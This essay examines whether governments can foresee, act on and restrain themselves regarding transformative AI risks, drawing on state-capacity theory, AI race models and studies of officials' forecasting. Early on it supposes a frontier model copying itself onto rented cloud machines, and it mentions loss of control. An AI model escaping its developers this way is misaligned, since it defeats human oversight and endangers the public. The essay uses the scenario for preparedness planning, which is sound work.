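# Can governments manage the risks of transformative AI? Foresight, capacity and restraint

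## What foresight, capacity and restraint mean for a government

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many plans for surviving its arrival give part of the work to governments, and so assume that governments have foresight, state capacity and restraint. Suppose a government learns from a company's own tests that an AI system due in a few months may be very dangerous. It needs foresight to judge whether the warning is sound, and how near and how large the danger is. It needs state capacity, meaning the people, laws and equipment with which to act. It also needs restraint to avoid making matters worse, for instance by taking the system for its own purposes or by acting in alarm against the wrong target.

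*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific case. An unreleased frontier model, one at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, copies itself from a company's computers to rented machines in the cloud. Who would notice? Which agency would be responsible, and whom should it consult? Does any law let an official demand access to the cloud provider or order a shutdown? A government can ask these questions without knowing how likely the event is, and if it cannot answer them, it has found a gap in its preparations.

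### Transformative AI and its dangers

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI of any kind that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving. Most people who hear the term imagine something smaller. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than any brought about by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is hard for governments to apply because nobody can observe a system's effect until it is deployed, and officials have to decide before then, using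 tests and arguments.

Transformative AI poses four kinds of danger. People may misuse it, for example to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Developers may lose control of systems that pursue aims nobody intended. A small group, perhaps inside the government, may use AI to seize power. States may go to war over who gets it first. At their worst, these are catastrophic risks, meaning they could cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a society's lasting loss of control over its future. The state protects people from terrorists and runaway systems, but it may well be the culprit in a coup or a war, so it needs restraint as well as competence.

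### Foresight

Foresight is judging a danger well enough, and early enough, to prepare for it. It fails when a government misses a real danger, believes in a false one, or expects the right kind of event but prepares for the wrong form of it. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread before they feel ill.

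The rules for drawing up such a register can also exclude some dangers. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years off, along with any that officials put below a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 years. Such rules tend to miss novel and highly uncertain risks, the sort advanced AI poses. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments stop ranking futures by likelihood and instead ask what they must be able to do across many different ones. This approach requires less foresight, but somebody must still imagine the scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would imagine others.

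### Capacity, and power over whom

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Pahlka (2024), writing about digital government in the United States, compares elected leaders to people steering a ship whose rudder has come loose from the helm, because the laws Congress passes only partly achieve their intended results. One of Pahlka's examples is relevant to AI, where governments must compete for scarce experts. In 2017 a Pentagon team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team urged him to apply for a job. The personnel office screened him out because it could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description. When the team intervened, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job after repeated appeals to increasingly senior officials.

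How much capacity a government needs depends on its strategy. Nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, requires inspectors and export controls. Resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, depends more on hospitals and well-defended networks. Much of this takes time to build. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. In a pilot they rated 13 of them against scenarios of lost control, concentrated power, biological attack and cyberattack. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyberattacks, which existing institutions can partly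 handle. In some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a government that had most of them might be no better off than one that had none. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the researchers did the rating themselves, no item had more than two raters, and they present the numbers as illustrations of a method.

Whether more capacity is good depends on who directs it. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her wish if the person is at hand. Subjects of ancient empires were fairly safe when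 they were out of the ruler's sight, but a modern tax office can reach people throughout the territory.

States can hold these powers in any combination. The feudal kingdoms of medieval Europe had little of either. Rome and Persia had despotic power but little infrastructural power, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had a good deal of both. Mann calls today's capitalist democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". A government's freedom to give orders does not ensure that it can carry them out. Mann observes, for example, that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Similarly, a ruler might be free to order an AI company to stop training a model but have no way to tell whether it had stopped.

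Infrastructural and despotic power are distinct but not wholly independent. Mann concedes that a state with extensive infrastructural power is more likely to gain despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. If one government set up a register of every large computing cluster, with a right of entry to each, as a safety measure, the next could use it as an instrument of control.

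Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, asks how to measure the quality of the bureaucracy that wields infrastructural power. He proposes measuring its capacity, which consists of resources and the professional training of officials, and its autonomy, which is freedom from detailed instructions. An air force has a lot of autonomy if the legislature orders a new fighter aircraft and leaves the rest to it, but very little if the legislature also picks the districts where the contractors must hire. The quality of government rises and then falls as autonomy grows, because officials with too little have no room for judgment and those with too much can choose their own goals. The best level is higher for skilled officials than for corrupt or incompetent ones. Fukuyama's examples of too much autonomy are Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second, whose armed services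 were so able and independent that they took control of foreign policy from the politicians.

The agencies that test frontier models face this problem on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026) need enough freedom to report unwelcome findings, but their role does not include deciding what the country wants from AI.

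According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), Fukuyama's critics commonly complained that he ignores governance by private actors and has no standard for what good governance would be. Both objections are strong ones for AI. Companies build the frontier models and know most about them, so a measure that covers only ministries will miss much of what decides the outcome. A state can also be extremely good at doing terrible things. Fukuyama admits that efficient concentration camp guards hardly make a state better governed than bribable ones would, but he sets the question aside to focus on measurement. The question can't be set aside for AI, and this section uses "restraint" to mean what his measures leave out.

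### Restraint and the ways it fails

Restraint is a government's ability to hold back from an action that is available and tempting. In *Federalist 51*, defending the draft US Constitution in 1788, James Madison wrote that "you must first enable the government to controul the governed" and then oblige it to control itself. He relied first on elections, and then on rival officeholders whose ambitions would check one another. Such checks work when some officeholder gains by objecting, but in a contest with a foreign power there may be no one who does.

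When restraint fails, a government takes a self-damaging action, one that leaves it worse off by its own aims. The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote about such actions in *The March of Folly* (1984), and *Alternative title* (Stabenow 2017) quotes her three tests: people must have seen at the time that the policy was counterproductive, a feasible alternative must have existed, and the policy must belong to a group and outlast any one political lifetime. The first test is worth keeping because it separates a failure of restraint from ignorance. The requirement that the policy last fits AI poorly, because a single leader could order an attack on a rival's data centers in an afternoon.

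A government can fail by doing the dangerous thing itself. It may give in to race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and take less care because each fears the other will get there first. One such race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race for AGI, run in the belief that the winner gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious security risks for the United States itself. A government may also build AI weapons that it would be safer without, or its leaders may use AI to seize control of their own country.

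A government can also overreact, doing more harm than the danger warrants through a crackdown, a harmful ban or a preventive war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the gravest version, in which a state that expects AGI to overturn the balance of power goes to war to secure the advantage or deny it to a rival. Smaller overreactions are common. Pahlka tells of an official in charge of a health data program who had picked up the message that AI was risky and told researchers that certain programs sending in data could not use "algorithms", a term that covers much ordinary arithmetic. The test for overreaction is proportionality, which *Incomplete assessments*, an analysis of COVID-19 policy, describes as whether the intensity, timing and scope of a response fit the scale of the problem, the evidence at hand and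 the wider consequences.

Alarm affects these failures differently. Fear of the technology may keep a government from racing, but it can also push it toward a ban or a strike. People who try to frighten governments into caution should consider both effects.

### Doing nothing

A government can also fail by not acting. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define inaction as a failure to intervene in a matter that is or might be the government's business, when plausible alternatives were available. They divide it into five types by cause: officials may calculate that it is better to wait, believe that the matter is not the state's business, be blocked by more powerful actors, lack the money or tools to act, or never notice the problem.

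A government that never notices a risk lacks foresight, and one without the tools to act lacks capacity. When a government does nothing out of conviction, or because its action is blocked, the reasons are political, and better forecasts or bigger budgets would not change them. Calculated waiting is harder to judge. It may be restraint at its best, and McConnell and 't Hart note the standard advice to avoid knee-jerk responses in a crisis, but from outside it looks much like drift. Some governments may be waiting for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. They are betting that one will come and that it will leave them time to act. Judging whether a government was right to wait means working out what would have happened had it acted, which is seldom easy.

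A government can respond to a risk but do so too slowly or do too little. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity*, a study of vaccination policy in Italy, calls this "under-reaction", a term it takes from the political scientist Moshe Maor. A government that sets up an institute to test AI models but gives it no power to demand access may still have under-reacted.

### How the abilities combine

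A state can have any one of the three abilities without the other two. Imperial Germany, for example, had capacity but lacked foresight and restraint. A government with excellent scientific advice, no agency able to act on it and a leader determined to race would have only foresight. The table gives an example of each combination of foresight and restraint.

| | With restraint | Without restraint |
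|---|---|---|
| **With foresight** | The US forgoes nuclear-ramjet cruise missiles | The US war in Vietnam |
| **Without foresight** | Infighting delays India's nuclear weapons program | The 2003 invasion of Iraq |

Both examples of restraint come from Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which surveys technologies that states delayed or gave up. The US gave up the ramjet missile out of concern over risk and treaty commitments. Political and bureaucratic quarrels slowed India's work on the bomb, without anyone having to judge it unwise. India's delay hardly shows an ability to exercise restraint, and nobody should count on it happening again. In Vietnam, one of Tuchman's main cases, the government pursued its policy despite forebodings. Governments misjudged the danger from Iraq and went to war on that basis.

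The table has no column for capacity because capacity multiplies the effects of a government's foresight and restraint, or of its lack of them. A rash government could do far more damage with high capacity than with low.

### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether governments have these abilities, and each has a main weakness.

- Formal models can explain why sensible officials reach bad outcomes, but the conclusions are only as good as the assumptions the modeler chose.
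- Tests of officials measure their calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) or their conduct in war games, where the players have little to lose.
- Surveys of many historical cases, which researchers first applied to this question in 2013, depend on what got written down, and Maas argues that they undercount restraint because weapons nobody built are easily forgotten.
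- Close studies of single cases invite hindsight, a fault for which the University of Sydney's *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman* takes her book to task.
- Audits can count staff, budgets and legal powers, none of which guarantees that an agency will perform.
- The record of AI policy since 2023 is the most direct evidence, but it is short and includes no catastrophe.
- Projections must build on forecasts of AI, and experts' timelines, as Mengesha and colleagues note, differ by orders of magnitude.

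## Models of why governments prepare too little and act too rashly

Several theories explain how a government full of sensible people can still neglect a danger, or rush into one, if its incentives reward doing so. They matter for AI because changing what officials stand to gain or lose might prevent these failures, but better advice would not.

### Voters and the price of prevention

An elected politician who spends money on preventing disasters needs voters to notice and approve. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether American voters do, using the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and records of federal spending and disaster damage in about 3,100 counties. It compares each county with itself over time, so a county's lasting political leanings could not produce the result, and it also allows for nationwide swings.

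Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

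Yet preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1 percent, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next election cycle by 0.105 percent, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle. The total rose to about $15 when they included later years, assuming a 4 percent interest rate and that preparations lose 6 percent of their value annually. This total is imprecise, with a standard error that puts it anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects the government had already chosen, so the next project would probably return less.

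Voters may ignore such a good investment because its benefits are shared. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals. Debris removal and other shared benefits did not win the president's party any votes. These incentives can also lead governments to overdo conspicuous precautions, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after the September 2001 attacks may be an example.

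A disaster elsewhere can change voters' minds for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year 64 percent of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond measure for flood control. In New Orleans, concern about the levees seems to have faded by 2008. California's response offers some encouragement to people who expect a warning shot to bring about action on AI, but the fading concern in New Orleans suggests that they would have to act quickly.

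Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not want prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less money for other programs. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Because people may support spending in a survey that they would not vote for, the researchers also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed as often as other measures.

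Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, since relief follows an event that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. If this explanation is right, publicizing prevention would be part of the solution. One federal program in the late 1990s gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for highly visible local preparations. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those places than elsewhere between the 1996 and 2000 elections, though other differences between the communities may explain this.

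Information about spending may not be enough, however. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

It is especially hard to win voters' support for preparing for an AI catastrophe. The benefits would be shared by everyone, nobody would receive a payment, and if the preparations worked, voters would see nothing happen. Floods recur often enough for voters to learn the value of levees, but voters have no similar experience with AI catastrophes.

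### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a government whose voters would reward preparation must decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, for example, to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers went on to design engines that relied on it. The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s and did not finish removing lead from ordinary road fuel until 1996.

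Whether a government should act early depends on the cost of control now and later, and on the chance that control will prove necessary. Suppose control costs 1 unit now and 10 units later. A government that wants the lowest expected cost should act now if it puts the chance above 1 in 10. Below that, waiting has the lower expected cost, and an official who waits and turns out to be wrong may still have judged well. A much smaller chance is enough to justify action if control may be impossible later, because the government must then weigh the cost of acting now against all the possible harm. For example, a government can order changes to an AI model before its release, but once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy.

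The dilemma assumes that nobody can foresee the harm early, which is sometimes false. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, when it was still new, but governments did not heed her warning. The dilemma is also weaker for technologies that remain easy to change. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. For AI, this might mean releasing a model in stages and testing it between stages to gather evidence before whole industries depend on it.

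Acting early has its own risk, because regulations become entrenched too. Companies build their businesses around a rule and lobby to keep it, even if the officials who wrote it misunderstood the danger.

### The race to the precipice

A government that waits for evidence, or slows down to take care, also has to consider rivals that may not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. The model has four main ingredients:

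- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is just as happy for a rival to succeed. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

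Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Start with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is a higher chance of disaster, but the team pays it only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the price balance when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

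1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en.

If two bitter enemies have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

If both teams learn that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, the weaker team drops all its precautions and scores 0.9, because it regards losing as no better than disaster. The stronger team can then keep a safety level of only 0.3, because with any more it would score below 0.9 and lose. The chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, the weaker team would cut its safety no lower than 0.3, because below that level it would do better to let the leader win. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent.

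These two teams are closer than most pairs would be, which makes openness look especially bad. The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The middle column of results covers teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. For these teams, the average chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

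| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If teams know nothing about capability, each has a smaller chance of winning in a larger field, so it expects to suffer the consequences of its own shortcuts less often, while the advantage from a shortcut stays the same. If every team knows every team's capability, a larger field is usually more dangerous because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win. In that case,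 with e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 0.5 percent with five teams and about 1.3 percent with two.

In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, than to know them, because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. If teams know their own capabilities, whether it is safer for them to know each other's too depends on how hostile they are, as the third row shows.

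### What later race models change

The 2013 result rests on strong assumptions: the highest score always wins, the teams choose only once, and bitter enemies regard a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. Later researchers relaxed each of them.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so that a small lead improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much the lead improves those odds. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners helps a state little, and two well-matched states that can see each other's capabilities have less reason to do it, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The warning about openness from Armstrong and colleagues holds only in highly decisive races. However, the danger rises if the loser's tests can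 also cause a disaster, because each state is then exposed to the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can keep to a pace that safety knowledge can match. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. Faster progress on safety favors restraint, while impatience favors racing. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals is dangerous, partly because the teams get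 no chance to react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the prospect of a big enough catastrophe could frighten states out of racing. Two states in their model choose to race or pause, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from losing control of the AI can exceed the value of winning. If both states consider that harm great enough, each prefers to pause. If they consider it somewhat smaller, a joint pause can hold, but only if each trusts the other to keep it. When the states are nearly level and think the harm would be small, both race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

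In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the number of firms passes a certain point, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A larger catastrophe is therefore a stronger reason to hold back only if one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival will run the same risk anyway, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Warning leaders about the danger would help in the first case but do little in the second, where they would first need some way to slow the rival down. A firm can sometimes do this by credibly committing to move cautiously, which in the model leads its competitors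 to slow down too.

Experiments with people give the models limited support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the limit was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed more reckless, though that result was weaker. The researchers found both patterns in analyses they had not planned. The setback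 hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

Lagging states might be more cautious than these volunteers. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is well behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Real arms races, such as the nuclear one, are a better guide to which of these models to believe.

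### A state strong enough to confiscate

Race models treat each state as a single player competing with other states, so they leave out the separate problem of how a government restrains itself toward its own citizens. The political scientist Barry Weingast wrote in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. An AI agency with the right to enter every data center poses the same problem, because it could use that power against citizens as well as to protect them.

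A ruler's self-interest gives merchants some protection from seizure. A ruler might have a choice between seizing 100 units of merchants' wealth once, after which they hide their money or leave, and taxing them 10 units a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent tax of 10 a year is worth 200, so a secure ruler chooses the tax. A ruler who expects to lose power within three years could collect at most 30 in taxes, and so seizes the wealth. Promises of restraint are therefore least reliable when a ruler is insecure or needs money urgently, as in a war.

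Institutions can make the promise more credible. Independent courts let citizens challenge a seizure before a judge whom the ruler cannot dismiss. A ruling against the government also publicly identifies the seizure as a violation. Weingast argued in 1997 that this matters because citizens can resist a ruler only if enough of them agree on what counts as a violation. Elections then give them an easy way to punish it. Divided powers add a further obstacle because a leader tempted to break the promise needs the consent of other officeholders.

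Limits of this kind can make a state stronger. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payments to his lenders, who had little recourse. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament gained control over taxes and spending, and government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this was because lenders had more reason to expect repayment. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that interest rates stayed high for decades, so investors may have taken much longer to trust the new arrangement.

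Checks that block abuses of government power also slow or block useful action. Suppose an action needs the consent of three bodies that decide independently. If each would approve a harmful seizure with probability 0.3, all three will approve it about 3 percent of the time. If each would approve a necessary emergency measure with probability 0.8, it will pass only 51 percent of the time. When one party controls all three bodies, their decisions are no longer independent, and the protection against abuse can largely disappear.

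Capacity conflicts with restraint because a government that can act within hours against a runaway AI has to bypass some of the people who might stop it from abusing that power. One compromise is emergency powers that expire unless the legislature renews them, though this depends on a legislature willing to let them lapse. Another is to give an agency narrow authority. For example, inspectors who can measure how much computing power a company uses, but cannot run its models, have less authority to abuse.

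Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), reply that capacity and restraint can grow together. They compare the power of the state with that of society, meaning people's ability to organize, protest, vote and hold officials to account. If the state is much stronger, it becomes despotic, and if society is much stronger, it prevents an effective state from forming. In the corridor between these extremes, each side's growth spurs the other's. A more capable state gives citizens a reason to organize, and citizens who can control the state are willing to trust it with more power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the scene in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice must run to stay where she is.

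Their formal model explains why the corridor is narrow. State and society both invest in power, and each has the most reason to invest when the two are closely matched, because a little extra effort may decide who prevails. Once one side is far behind, it gives up and the gap widens. Countries that start slightly different can therefore end up with very different kinds of state.

The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of society's power that is independent of how well it restrains the state. It also describes changes that usually took generations. If a government's power grew suddenly, as it might with advanced AI, courts, newspapers and voters could fall too far behind to catch up.

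## Tests of officials: forecasting records and war games

Researchers have scored real officials' forecasts and observed their choices in simulated crises to test whether they neglect dangers or race toward them, as the formal models suggest they might. The forecasting studies are much stronger evidence because they cover thousands of judgments with known answers.

### How to score a forecast

A single event seldom reveals whether a forecaster is any good. If an analyst gives a coup a 70 percent chance and no coup happens, the analyst may have misjudged the situation or been unlucky. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and check their calibration. An analyst who gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance is well calibrated if eight of them happen, overconfident if only five do, and underconfident if all ten do.

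The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives each of ten events an 80% chance, the squared gap is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for each event that happens and 0.8² = 0.64 for each one that does not. If eight happen, the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. The score is 0.34 if five happen and 0.04 if all ten happen.

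An analyst who answered "50 percent" every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, which is better than the overconfident analyst's score. The underconfident analyst has the best score of the three because, although the analyst was too cautious, every event rated as likely did happen. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for the skill of separating events that will happen from events that will not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without this skill. If half of all events happen, someone who says "50 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

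### Canada's intelligence reports

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government from 2005 to 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened. The reports contained 2,315 outright forecasts, of which Mandel and Barnes kept 1,514 after removing those without a number, those too vague to check and a few others.

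The forecasts were very accurate. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave what actually happened a better than even chance. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gave every event the same average probability. By a related measure, the forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

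The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes found that making every forecast more extreme with a formula would have corrected most of this underconfidence. The formula, which turns a forecast of 75 percent into about 92 percent, cut the average miscalibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome. This had little effect on measured accuracy: when they included these forecasts with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started from 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the results were good because analysts stuck to easy topics.

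### Officials answering alone

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reached a much gloomier result. From 2015 to 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four colleges, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. About three quarters were military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. In most classes more than 90 percent took part, so the sample was not limited to officials who enjoy such tests.

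Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. The surveys yielded 63,130 judgments. When officials put the chance at 90 percent, the statement was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to everything.

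The officials knew something, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence canceled out the benefit, and 96 percent of them would have scored better had they made every judgment less extreme. The overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups. It also persisted when officials expressed their judgments in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

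Friedman also found that officials too readily believed whatever he asked them about. He asked half of a group for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chances of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. If the same bias affects judgments about AI, an official asked "Is our rival close to a breakthrough?" will tend to overestimate the chance. Friedman advises officials to spread their probability over several explanations.

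Brief training improved the officials' forecasts. Those who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. The trained officials still did worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" to every question. Friedman could survey each person only once, so he could not tell how long the effect lasts.

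### Why the results differ

The two studies tested different things, so their findings on whether officials are too timid or too sure don't necessarily conflict. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, on a wide range of subjects, with nothing at stake. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialized in. Their managers reviewed each forecast, other experts often commented on the drafts, and the analysts had to defend their conclusions to skeptical readers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious, and cite experiments in which people who had to justify their judgments became less overconfident.

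The choice of questions may matter too. Analysts can avoid forecasting where there is little evidence, while people taking a survey must answer whatever they are asked, and people are usually most overconfident on hard questions. The Canadian data are some evidence against this explanation, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions. But a question that is hard for a specialist may still be easier than one far outside a colonel's field.

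Friedman asked mostly about facts, and only about 2,500 of the judgments he collected were forecasts. This limitation matters less because the officials were, if anything, more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts.

Institutional review does not guarantee good forecasts. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal reports of the intelligence agencies' joint view. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but they improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them poorly calibrated overall. The Canadian unit may have been unusually good.

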